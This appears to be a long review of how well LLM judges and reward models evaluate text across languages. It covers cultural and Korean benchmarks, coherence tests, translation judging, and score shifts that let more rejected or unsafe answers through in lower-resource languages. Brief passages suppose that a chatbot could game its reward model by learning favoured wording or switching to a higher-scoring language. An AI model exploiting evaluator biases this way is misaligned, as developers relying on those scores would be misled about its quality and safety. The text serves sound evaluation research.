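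The evidence is weaker for generative judges because the researchers measured the probability each judge assigned to the answer's text, not its verdict, and rephrasing a sentence can easily change that probability. Still, a classifier whose score depends more on wording than on whether the custom is real would be risky in training, since a chatbot could learn the wording alone. The paper also proposes a training method that makes generative judges write down cultural criteria before giving a verdict.

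### What carried over to Korean

Son, Ko and colleagues' benchmark, KUDGE, comes closer to a local standard. The team wrote 90 instructions in Korean, mostly about Korean culture, and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen annotators graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and a rubric for each question. The researchers then matched answers that scored above 3 with answers that scored 2 or less, which produced 818 preference pairs with a fairly clear winner.

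Reward models trained on English did well on these pairs. FsfairX reached 90.2%, ahead of the best generative judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89.1%), and of GPT-4o (87.8%). Greater proficiency in Korean didn't seem to help much. HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, scored 85.1%. EXAONE, an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on English and Korean, scored about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, at 82%.

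Son and colleagues suggest that much of the ability to judge doesn't depend on language. They support this with a regression in which English RewardBench scores predicted Korean judging better than Korean language skills did, after adjusting for model size. But the reported statistics imply that the regression included only about eight models, and that a fit this good would arise by chance roughly one time in six.

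Better evidence comes from Prometheus 2, a judge trained mainly on English feedback. Its larger version graded 46% of Korean answers correctly, compared with 23% for its base model, Mixtral. The smaller version improved on its own base model by a similar amount, but much of that gain may come from following the required output format, which the base model failed to do 64% of the time.

Grading was harder than ranking. GPT-4o came within half a point of the human grade for only 61% of answers, compared with 31% for guessing.

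Recognising false statements was harder still. The researchers took answers that people had graded above 4, and an annotator inserted an error into each, ranging from a single wrong word to an altered paragraph. They kept 54 answers in which all three reviewers could identify the error. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers one at a time, each pointed out the error in only 9 of the 54. Of the 34 single-word errors, GPT-4o identified one and Claude none.

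The generative judges did better when they saw the original next to the altered version. Claude preferred the original in 68.5% of pairs and GPT-4o in 66.7%, although both sometimes invented a reason for their choice. FsfairX preferred it in only 38.9%, after scoring 90.2% on the ordinary pairs. With so few pairs, 38.9% is not clearly different from guessing, but it does mean FsfairX's success in Korean didn't depend on checking Korean facts. It probably recognised complete, well-organised answers, as it had learned to do in English.

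The study has no English version of the altered answers, so the judges might have missed a wrong date in American history just as often. In that case, the problem would be fact-checking in general rather than Korean. All these judges are from 2024, and newer ones may catch more of these errors.

### One standard or many?

The KUDGE rankings are a good argument for using one standard of helpfulness everywhere. Koreans and English speakers both prefer answers that follow the instruction, cover the whole question and are easy to understand. A shared standard is also much cheaper and lets small languages benefit from the large amount of English preference data.

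People who want each community to supply its own labels can cite the success of Chinese preferences in Cheems and of local safety examples in Aakanksha and colleagues' work. And if US annotators define helpfulness for everyone, people elsewhere have no say in what their chatbots learn to do.

The most relevant evidence would come from asking several people in each of two communities to compare the same answers, but neither side has it. If two Koreans agree on 75% of pairs and a Korean and a German agree on 74%, separate labels for each community would add almost nothing. If the Korean and the German agree on only 60%, a shared judge would often be wrong for one of them. Differences within a community can also be large. KUDGE's annotators used the same rubric and reference answer, but their grades differed by more than one point for about 16% of answers.

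It is also unclear how small a community should be. CARB treats Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan as one culture, and Spain and Mexico as another. Separate labels from each country would be more local, but each country would have less data.

A shared written standard doesn't guarantee the same verdicts either. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six inexpensive language models judge Korean support dialogues and found that writing the rules in Korean instead of English could change the verdict on the same dialogue. The study had no human labels, so it can't establish which verdict was right.

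On the current evidence, a shared standard is a reasonable default for judging whether an answer is complete, well organised and responsive to the request. The errors planted in KUDGE don't count against a shared standard, because Koreans and Americans agree that a false statement makes an answer worse. A judge that misses such an error lacks information about Korea, and new preference labels are an inefficient way to supply it.

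Local labels are more valuable for manners and forms of address, where speakers of the language are the only authority. They help less with values, because people in the same country disagree. If 60% of a country's people hold one view, a judge trained on the majority's answer will give lower scores to answers that suit the other 40%.

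## Can they recognise incoherent or faulty text in a language they barely know?

Coherence should be easier to judge across cultures than manners or values, because people everywhere object to text that contradicts itself. But few multilingual tests explicitly score coherence in HelpSteer2's sense of clear, self-consistent and logically ordered text. The nearest evidence comes from tests of related faults, such as mismatched questions, stray foreign words and bad translations. Judges catch many of these faults in widely used languages. In low-resource languages, they tend to give sound and faulty text more similar scores, and at least one judge has generated explanations for such scores that were unrelated to the text.

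### Intact and shuffled reading exercises

Son and colleagues built the Language Consistency subset of MM-Eval from Belebele, a collection of reading exercises that human translators put into 122 languages. Each prompt asks for a multiple-choice reading test in a particular language. The good answer is an original exercise, with its passage, question and four options. The bad answer combines parts of different exercises. In one bad answer, a passage about courier companies precedes a question about who began a period of colonisation, and the options include "Football" and "Photographing wildflowers".

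The subset has the same 50 exercises in every language, shuffled the same way. Son and colleagues kept the task easy on purpose. Anyone who reads the language would see at once which exercise makes sense, so a judge that fails probably isn't following the text. However, the passage itself stays intact, so the judge only has to notice that the parts don't belong together, not that the grammar is bad or the argument muddled.

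The judges scored each exercise on its own. Son and colleagues plotted the average scores from GPT-4, Prometheus 2 (8x7B) and Skywork against each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For all three, the gap between intact and shuffled exercises tended to narrow as that share fell. Other researchers had found that low-resource languages receive higher scores on average, but here only the shuffled exercises scored higher, and the intact ones scored lower.

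### The Language Consistency Index

Son and colleagues summarise this narrowing in one number per judge. Let $\Delta S_i$ be the average score of the intact exercises in language $i$ minus the average score of the shuffled ones. The Language Consistency Index divides each gap by the largest gap in any language and averages the results over all $N$ languages:

$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

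Suppose a judge has a gap of 4.0 in English, 3.6 in Korean and 2.0 in Amharic. Dividing each by 4.0 gives 1, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.8.

The index measures how consistent a judge is across languages, not how accurate it is. If the three gaps were 0.4, 0.36 and 0.2, the index would still be 0.8, although the judge would barely score coherent text above incoherent text in any language. A judge with a gap of 0.1 in every language would get a perfect 1.0. So would a judge that preferred the shuffled exercises by the same margin in every language, because the minus signs cancel. The index can also fall when a judge improves. If the original English gap grew to 5.0 and the other original gaps stayed the same, the index would drop from 0.8 to 0.71.

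The index uses differences, so it also misses any bonus or penalty that applies to a whole language. A judge could take a point off every Amharic answer, good or bad, without changing its index.

OpenAI's models reached an index near or above 0.8, while the open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6. The comparison may be slightly unfair to classifiers. Prometheus 2 grades from 1 to 5, so its gap can never exceed 4, but a classifier's scores have no upper limit, and a single language with an unusually large gap lowers the classifier's whole index. But this can't be the main reason for the difference, because the open generative judges also scored low.

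### Invented feedback

Son and colleagues read the feedback that Prometheus 2 wrote with its scores to find out why the scores drifted towards the middle. The feedback was in English whatever the language of the exercise, and it often described things that weren't there.

One exercise has a passage about when human ancestors began to walk upright, and asks for the earliest date a species may have walked on two legs. Prometheus 2 gave the English version 5 out of 5 and the version in Malayalam, a language of southern India, 1 out of 5. According to its feedback on the Malayalam version, the passage was about world population growth and the question was about the battery life of a device called "Spreechie".

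The opposite happened with the courier exercise. The shuffled English version got a 1 for the right reason, but the Amharic version got a 5. The feedback on the Amharic version praised a passage about library services for supporting a clear question about cultural activities.

The Malayalam feedback is partly related to the real exercise. Both mention *Homo erectus*, and the feedback describes answer options starting at 7 years, while the exercise has an option of seven million years. The judge seems to have recognised a name and a number and made up the rest.

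An average score near the middle can hide confident verdicts. If a judge gives 5s and 1s almost at random, intact and shuffled exercises will both average about 3, but a developer looking for 3s as a sign of uncertainty would find none. To someone who can't read Malayalam, a detailed explanation in fluent English also looks like proof that the judge understood the text.

Someone who knows the language has to compare the explanation with the text. *SambaLingo* (2024), a paper on teaching language models new languages, describes a small check in which native speakers read a few of GPT-4's explanations and all agreed that it clearly understood the content. This doesn't contradict the findings on Prometheus 2, which is a weaker model, and a few examples can't rule out that GPT-4 sometimes invents things. Nobody can check a classifier reward model this way, because it outputs a score without an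 explanation.

### Stray words, rhymes and homophones

MM-Eval has 1,203 pairs of answers that test whether judges penalise an answer for slipping into another language. They cover Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. GPT-4o wrote the original answers, which the researchers revised or discarded. GPT-4o then made the worse versions by inserting words from other languages. In a Basque answer about city parks, for example, "urban green spaces" and "mental health" replace the Basque terms.

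A smaller set of 450 pairs tests knowledge of the language itself, through rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order. One English pair contrasts a list of real homophones, such as "break" and "brake", with a list that includes "ears" and "nose". Accuracies on both sets (in %):

| Model | Kind | Language mixing | Rhymes, homophones, alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | generative judge | 97.6 | 60.4 |
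| FsfairX | classifier | 87.8 | 79.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 83.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4 | generative judge | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | generative judge | 69.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | generative judge | 53.7 | 64.6 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge trained on data it generated itself, caught almost all the mixed answers but did little better than guessing on the word tasks. How well a judge spots one kind of fault therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will spot another.

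GPT-4o missed 31% of the faults it had inserted on request. It can surely detect an English phrase in a Basque sentence, so these misses may be criterion failures, like many of the failures in the safety tests. GPT-4o may even process the corrupted answer more easily, since it handles English better than Basque.

Basque is the only low-resource language in the mixing test, and its effect on scores varied widely between judges. Prometheus 2 (8x7B) dropped from 84.9% in Spanish to 60.2% in Basque and GPT-4 from 86.7% to 77.1%, but Skywork scored slightly higher in Basque (86.1%) than in Spanish (83.9%). A model doesn't need much Basque to notice an English phrase, so a high score here is weak evidence that it could spot a badly built Basque sentence.

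Son and colleagues report that accuracy on the word tasks was 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English. Galician is the only low-resource language in the set, and German was harder than Galician. GPT-4 scored 97.3% in English, 92.0% in Galician and 79.3% in German, and Skywork's scores followed the same order. German has far more text online than Galician, so its lower scores may be due to more difficult word lists.

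### Better and worse translations

A bad translation can be ungrammatical, incoherent, or fluent but wrong. M-RewardBench includes 800 pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese. Gureja and colleagues took them from MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators had scored five translations of each text on a scale from 1 to 6. Easy pairs contain the best and worst of the five, while hard pairs contain two of the other three, with scores that are similar but differ by at least half a point.

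Averaging the results of the ten best models gives these accuracies (in %):

| Task | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 83.7 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 96.5 |
| Hard pairs | 61.8 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 80.5 |

The models usually recognised a clearly bad translation. On the hard German pairs, they were right only 62% of the time, although German is one of the languages they know best. Some of these errors may come from the labels, because half a point on a six-point scale is a small difference that another translator might reverse.

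Models mostly did better on translations out of English than on translations into it. Each direction has its own texts and translations, so the faults in the Chinese translations may just have been easier to detect. That seems more plausible than models being better at detecting faults in Chinese than in English.

Classifiers scored almost as well as generative judges on this task. URM, whose score on ordinary chat fell by more than 20 points outside English, averaged 79.8% here, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. This may be partly because either the source text or the translation is always in English, which gives an English-trained model something familiar to compare with, unlike a chatbot's answer written directly in Chinese.

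General language models may also not be the best tool for judging translations. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* summarises a study in which prompted open models, including Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, generally predicted human ratings less well than models trained specifically to estimate translation quality. The prompted models are now several generations old.

### Does the text sound right to a native speaker?

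All these tests use faults that researchers planted or picked out. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) instead compares GPT-4's scores with those of native speakers on about 7,400 ordinary machine-written texts in nine languages. Three people scored each text for five qualities. The closest to fluency was linguistic acceptability, or whether a text sounds right to a native speaker, which was scored from 0 to 2.

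The measure of agreement was a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each possible score and equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. On linguistic acceptability, GPT-4's agreement with the annotators' majority was 0.89, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. On whether the text had followed its instructions, the figures were 0.76 and 0.88. Across all five qualities, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.97 in English but 0.82 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese.

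These figures overstate how well GPT-4 judges text. Most of the texts were good, and GPT-4 gave the top score, 2, in most cases, including many where the annotators disagreed or gave a lower score. A judge that gave every text a 2 would also have agreed with people most of the time. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether GPT-4 agreed with people because it judged the texts well or because it tends to give top scores.

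Hada and colleagues also shuffled 10% of the words in each text and checked whether GPT-4 lowered its score for linguistic acceptability. When the text was a document written from a short prompt, GPT-4 never did so in Chinese or Japanese. They suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive to faults in these languages, or that their word order is flexible. Flexible word order is a poor explanation for Chinese, whose grammar relies heavily on word order. The shuffling may also have barely changed the texts. Neither language puts spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would have found hardly anything to shuffle.

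To get more bad texts for the follow-up, *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write both good and deliberately bad summaries of news articles, and kept 100 summaries in each of ten languages. Native speakers gave the top score for linguistic acceptability to 65% of the good summaries and 62% of the bad ones. GPT-4 evidently often fails to write badly even when told to, so garbled text is still rare in this dataset.

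Agreement on linguistic acceptability, again as a weighted F1, varied enormously between languages:

| Language | Between native speakers | GPT-4 with native speakers | PaLM 2 with native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

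Swahili is near the top and Japanese near the bottom, so the amount of available text can't explain this order. The Bengali result is also too low to be explained only by GPT-4 not understanding the language, because picking one of the three scores at random would give at least 0.33. GPT-4 must have differed systematically from Bengali speakers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to choose the middle score, agreed with them more often (0.44). Perhaps the Bengali speakers often gave a 1 where GPT-4 gave a 2, in which case GPT-4 was too lenient rather than unable to read the text.

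Hada and colleagues also compared the reasons given for the scores. PaLM 2 gave an Arabic summary full marks for linguistic acceptability while remarking that it "lacks natural rhythm and intonation". It took a point off a Chinese summary for adding nothing new to the article, though a summary isn't supposed to. The human annotators also sometimes let one quality influence their score for another. Two of them marked down the language of the Arabic summary, but their comments were about its length and missing content.

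### Coherence by name

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) explicitly scores coherence, in machine-written dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Estonian annotators rated 84% of the Estonian dialogues as coherent but gave them an average of only 2.1 out of 3 for fluency. The dialogues were too formal and read like translations from English.

The language model judges agreed only partly with the Estonian annotators. Their coherence rankings changed from one language to another, while rankings based on surface measures stayed fairly stable. Some of the changes could reflect real differences in quality, since a chatbot may write better Finnish than Hungarian. The human ratings were not very reliable either, with a kappa between annotators of only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency.

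*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, reports a much more encouraging result. The average score from three language model judges correlated with the average from three people at 0.78 in low-resource languages, about the same as in high-resource ones (0.80). But the judges never saw the low-resource text, only English that had been translated into the other language and back. This can reveal lost meaning, but the translation back into English may also fix clumsy grammar before a judge sees it.

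When the judges have to read the low-resource text itself, agreement can be far weaker. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared language model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For language correctness it was 0.16, which is not clearly different from zero. (The reported statistics imply only about 100 texts, so the differences between these three numbers are uncertain too.)

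The Bashkir judges also scored within a narrow range, much as GPT-4 and Skywork did on the shuffled exercises. Native speakers' average scores for the models they rated ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. On language correctness, the judges ranked the base version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, above an 8-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, whereas native speakers ranked the Yandex model higher.

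## Does the same score mean the same quality in every language?

Scores can bunch together, like the Bashkir judges' scores, but they can also lose meaning by shifting between languages. A reward model might rank answers correctly in every language but score everything in Hindi three points higher than the same content in English. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a developer who filters answers with one threshold for all languages would let through far more bad answers in Hindi. Training on preference pairs permits such shifts, and a direct test of eight models found that all of them scored the same content differently in different languages.

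### Why preference pairs don't fix the scale

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose a trained reward model gives the score $r(x,y)$, and let $\ell(x)$ be the language of the prompt $x$. A second model adds a constant $b$ for each language:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b_{\ell(x)}$$

Both answers in a preference pair have the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

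$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The two models therefore have the same loss on every pair and the same accuracy in every language. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes this as a well-known limit on what preferences can determine. Collecting more pairs doesn't remove it, because even a million Hindi pairs would teach the model only how Hindi answers compare with one another, not with English ones.

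Suppose a model scores two English answers and their exact Hindi translations as follows:

| Language | Better answer | Worse answer | Difference | Passes a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | −1 | 3 | the better answer |
| Hindi | 5 | 2 | 3 | both answers |

In both languages, the model predicts a 95% chance that a person prefers the better answer, and the loss is 0.05. But the worse Hindi answer gets the same score as the better English one. To treat the two languages alike, the developer would need a threshold of 4.5 for Hindi.

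Pairs that compare an English answer with a Hindi one would teach the model how the language of the *answer* should affect the score, but a constant that depends on the language of the *prompt* would still cancel within each pair. Absolute labels, such as the 0-to-4 ratings in HelpSteer2 or the safe and unsafe labels behind Dai and colleagues' cost model, can fix the scale. However, labels on English text fix it only for English, so a cost of zero might not mean "borderline" in Hindi too.

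Another option is to shift the scores so that they average zero for every prompt, which *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions as a common step before reinforcement learning. This removes the constant, but it also removes real differences in quality between languages. If a chatbot writes worse answers in Hindi than in English, the scores in both languages will still average zero.

The problem affects reinforcement learning less than it affects filtering. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that reward functions differing only by such a constant lead to the same optimal chatbot under the usual RLHF objective, because the constant depends only on the prompt and the chatbot can't increase it by changing its answer.

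All this establishes only that scores *can* shift between languages. It doesn't predict whether they do, or in which direction.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight models score the same answers in 23 languages. They took 400 answers per language from RewardBench and M-RewardBench, split equally between ordinary chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety. They used only the rejected answer from each pair, because the scores of rejected answers vary widely instead of clustering at the top of the scale.

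Four of the models were generative judges, which graded each answer from 1 to 5. The other four were classifier reward models, including URM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Classifiers use very different scales, so the researchers standardised each one's scores before averaging them. These are the average scores in some of the languages:

| Language | Generative judges (1 to 5) | Classifiers (standardised) |
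|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The generative judges gave Hindi answers half a point more than Italian ones. The classifiers gave their lowest scores to English. In general, the less text a language has in Common Crawl, the higher the classifiers scored it (Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.81). The link was weaker for the generative judges. Indonesian is one exception, since it has much less text online than Chinese but the classifiers scored both equally low.

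Models ranked answers least accurately on M-RewardBench in Persian, Hebrew, Hindi and Greek, yet all four are among the seven highest-scoring languages for both kinds of model. The models therefore score bad answers most leniently in the languages where they are worst at recognising them.

The languages at the extremes were more consistent across models than the size of the shifts. The correlation between two models' average scores by language was 0.59 for URM and Skywork-Llama, which share a base model, and close to zero for some pairs of unrelated models. A developer therefore has to measure each model's shifts separately.

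The Bradley-Terry loss can't be the whole cause, because the generative judges grade on a fixed scale and their scores still shifted. Part of that shift may come from their instructions, which the researchers also translated into each language. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* found that translating the instructions alone can change a verdict. The classifiers received no instructions, so translated instructions can't explain their shifts.

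Zhou and colleagues also tested two more generative judges on safety and hard chat. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the highest and lowest average grades were 0.63 points apart on safety and 0.55 on hard chat. With Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, they were 1.28 and 0.71 points apart. Both judges again gave higher grades in languages with less text, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model and Qwen3-32B a mid-sized one, both from 2025, so although the paper calls them frontier judges, the results don't show how the strongest current models behave.

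### What one threshold does

To measure the practical effect, the researchers set one threshold for each model and category at the median score, so about half of all answers passed, and then calculated the acceptance rate in each language. For the classifiers, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 43.0 points in hard chat, 36.9 in safety, 33.8 in ordinary chat and 20.1 in reasoning. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was 19.6 points in safety and 14.0 in hard chat. For Qwen3-32B, it was 32.7 in safety and 29.7 in hard chat.

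The paper gives 43 points as the maximum gap, but this seems to be an average over the four classifiers, and single models can have larger gaps. Skywork-Llama accepted 23% of the safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, a gap of 44 points. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so the gap is hard to see from pairwise accuracy alone.

One of the safety prompts asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise, and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-Llama ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English, too low to pass the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, high enough to pass.

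Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety filters are more likely to let through harmful content in lower-resource languages. This is plausible, but some of the rejected answers in the safety category are needless refusals rather than harmful text, and letting those through does less damage.

They also state that these gaps occur despite pairwise accuracies above 90%, but only some results are that accurate. On ordinary chat and safety, the eight models average between 80.0% and 90.9%, and URM reached just 56% on Hebrew chat. They report no accuracies for hard chat, the category with the largest gap. They also count a tie as a correct ranking, which raises the accuracy of judges that can only give whole grades from 1 to 5. Their main point still holds, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even among the results with more than 95% accuracy.

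A real safety filter would be much stricter than one that passes half of all rejected answers. A stricter threshold shrinks the gap between two languages' pass rates in percentage points but increases their ratio. Suppose the scores of rejected answers in two languages follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a threshold halfway between their averages produces a gap of 43 points. If the developer raises the threshold until only 1% of rejected answers pass in the language with the lower average, about 12% still pass in the other.

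Uneven filtering also affects systems already in use. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, flagged about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. In that case the language with less text online was filtered more strictly, so developers can't tell which way scores will shift between languages without measuring them.

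### Does uncertainty raise the scores?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model lowers its expectations when it is unsure what good text looks like in a language. They measured uncertainty by how surprising an answer was to the language model underneath each classifier. If the answer consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and $c$ is the prompt, its summed negative log-likelihood is

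$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

The sum is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Because the content is meant to be the same in every language, the researchers take a higher sum as a sign that the language itself is harder for the model. Averaged over all four classifiers, languages with higher sums received higher scores (Spearman's correlation was +0.81).

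However, the sum may mostly reflect the number of tokens. For URM's base model, it averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token was almost the same (33.97 and 33.52). Hebrew text gets a higher sum mainly because the model splits it into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging per token hides the uncertainty, since harder languages have both more surprise and more tokens. But these numbers would also fit a classifier that favours longer sequences of tokens.

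The values per token also look too high to be right. Guessing at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 11.8, so a value above 33 would mean the model predicts ordinary text far worse than random guessing does.

The researchers also measured uncertainty without using token probabilities. For two of the generative judges, they sampled five judgments of each answer and measured how much they differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement received higher grades, with correlations of +0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and +0.65 for Llama 3.1. The correlations were weak among individual answers (+0.19 and +0.24). For URM, they measured the disagreement between its scores for five qualities, which had a correlation of +0.92 with the overall score of individual answers. Such a high correlation suggests that the two measures partly capture the same thing. If an answer's helpfulness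 score rises and its complexity score doesn't, both the disagreement and the overall score can increase.

The correlation with summed NLL across languages also varied by classifier and category. It was clearly positive for nine of the 16 classifier-category pairs and clearly negative for one, Skywork-Gemma on reasoning (−0.66). The other six showed no clear correlation.

To find out whether uncertainty accounts for the whole shift, the researchers compared three regressions. The first predicted an answer's score from its summed NLL, the second from its language, and the third from both. If languages differed only because of uncertainty, adding the language to the first regression would not improve it. In 15 of the 16 combinations it did. The improvement varied a lot, as three of them show (share of the variation in scores that each regression explains, in %):

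| Classifier and category | Summed NLL | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, hard chat | 1.4 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B, reasoning | 21.9 | 0.7 | 24.6 |
| URM, safety | 11.5 | 2.4 | 12.4 |

Language explains far more of the variation in Skywork-Llama's scores in hard chat than the summed NLL does, but the reverse is true for BTRM in reasoning. In all 16 combinations of model and category, most of the variation comes from something else, presumably the content of the answers.

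They also ran a separate regression within each language. If uncertainty raises scores, more surprising answers in Hindi, for example, should score higher than less surprising ones. URM followed this pattern in all 23 languages in safety but did the opposite in all 23 in hard chat, so uncertainty as measured here can't be the only cause of the shifts. However, within one language, the sum used to measure uncertainty also grows with answer length, so these regressions may partly measure whether longer rejected answers are better or worse.

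### Could the translations explain the shift?

The comparison relies on the texts having the same content in every language. Gureja and colleagues translated them with Google Translate, and people only checked the result. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly describe the texts as professionally translated by people.

Bad translation could raise or lower the scores. If it only made answers clumsier, scores should be lower in the languages that Google Translate handles worst, so the true shift would be larger than the measured one. But these are rejected answers, and translation can also hide their faults, in which case a higher score would be partly deserved. For example, an insult may come out milder in Greek, or a subtle error in an argument may become too vague to notice.

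Only the English text is untranslated, so comparisons with English are the least trustworthy. Comparing Hindi with Italian is fairer because both are translations, but the generative judges still scored them half a point apart. Having people translate a few hundred of the answers, then rescoring them, would show how much of the difference in scores remains.

Until then, the best evidence against translation as the main cause comes from MM-Eval's human-translated reading exercises, where the shuffled versions still scored higher in low-resource languages.

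### Why good answers can score lower

In MM-Eval, however, Son and colleagues found that the intact exercises scored lower in low-resource languages. Fu and Liu tested only good answers, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites their study among several in which judges gave lower scores to low-resource languages. This seems to contradict the finding that such languages get higher scores.

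The results are consistent when good and bad answers are considered separately. Scores went up for bad answers, both in the 23-language test, which used only rejected answers, and in MM-Eval's shuffled exercises. Where researchers scored good answers, the scores went down.

There are two ways for a bad answer's score to rise. Either every score in the language shifts upwards, or the scores move towards the middle:

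| Scores | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | −1 |
| Hindi, if all scores shift by 0.6 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Hindi, if scores move towards the middle | 1.4 | −0.4 |

Someone who sees only the bad answers can't tell the two cases apart. Some results in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* point to the second. The classifiers' scores are more spread out in English (a standard deviation of 5.92) than in Persian, Turkish or Hindi (about 4.7). The shifts are also largest in the categories where the English answers scored worst, as they would be if all scores were moving towards the middle. The gap between Greek and English was 1.62 standardised points in hard chat and 1.46 in safety, compared with 0.77 in ordinary chat and 0.45 in reasoning.

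A general upward shift may still exist on top of this. The studies also cover different languages. MM-Eval's exercises include many languages with very little text online, while the lower-resource languages in M-RewardBench are ones like Greek and Hebrew. The most direct way to settle the question would be to score both the chosen and the rejected answers with the same eight models.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses average scores to compare a chatbot's quality between languages. If scores move towards the middle, a chatbot that writes badly in Hindi will look better than it is, and one that writes well will look worse. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that evaluations often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, as one would expect from such a shift where most answers are poor.

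### When answers in two languages compete

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could learn to earn higher rewards by switching to a language in which its reward model gives higher scores for the same quality. This could happen only if the score depends on the language of the answer, since the chatbot can't control the prompt. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the answer's language from that of the prompt's language, because they always translated both together.

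*Fairness or Fluency?* separated them, but only for generative judges. Seven judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. A judge with no language preference would be equally accurate whichever language the correct answer was in. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, so they favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse still favoured English almost every time, while M-Prometheus favoured the language of the question.

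Judges that compare answers in two languages tend to favour English, although classifiers that score one answer at a time gave English their lowest scores. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. An English answer may look more convincing next to a Swahili one, but a judge that scores the Swahili answer alone doesn't make that comparison. A developer therefore can't use pointwise scores to predict which language a judge will favour when it compares two answers directly.

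Familiarity with the text explains only part of the preference. Judges tended to favour the answer that was less surprising to them, but the correlation was only −0.3 to −0.4. *Fairness or Fluency?* looks most closely at M-Prometheus comparing English and Chinese answers, and in that case the judge still favoured English when both answers were equally surprising.

### A separate threshold for each language

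The simplest correction is to estimate each language's shift and subtract it. If $\mu_\ell$ is the average score in language $\ell$ and $\mu$ the average over all languages, the offset and the corrected score are

$$\hat b_\ell = \mu_\ell - \mu, \qquad s' = s - \hat b_\ell$$

Applying a threshold $T$ to the corrected scores is the same as applying $T + \hat b_\ell$ to the original ones, so in practice each language gets its own threshold. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the four classifiers. The gap between the most and least accepted languages shrank as follows (in percentage points, averaged over the classifiers):

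| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Hard chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

Over the 16 combinations of classifier and category, the gap fell by 60.9% on average. The paper also reports that the correction removed all differences between the languages' average scores, but subtracting each language's own average would do this with any data. The researchers also seem to have estimated the offsets on the same answers they corrected, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new answers.

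Part of the remaining gap arises because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, so two languages with the same average can still have different shares of answers above a threshold. Dividing the scores by each language's standard deviation could correct this, but the researchers didn't test it.

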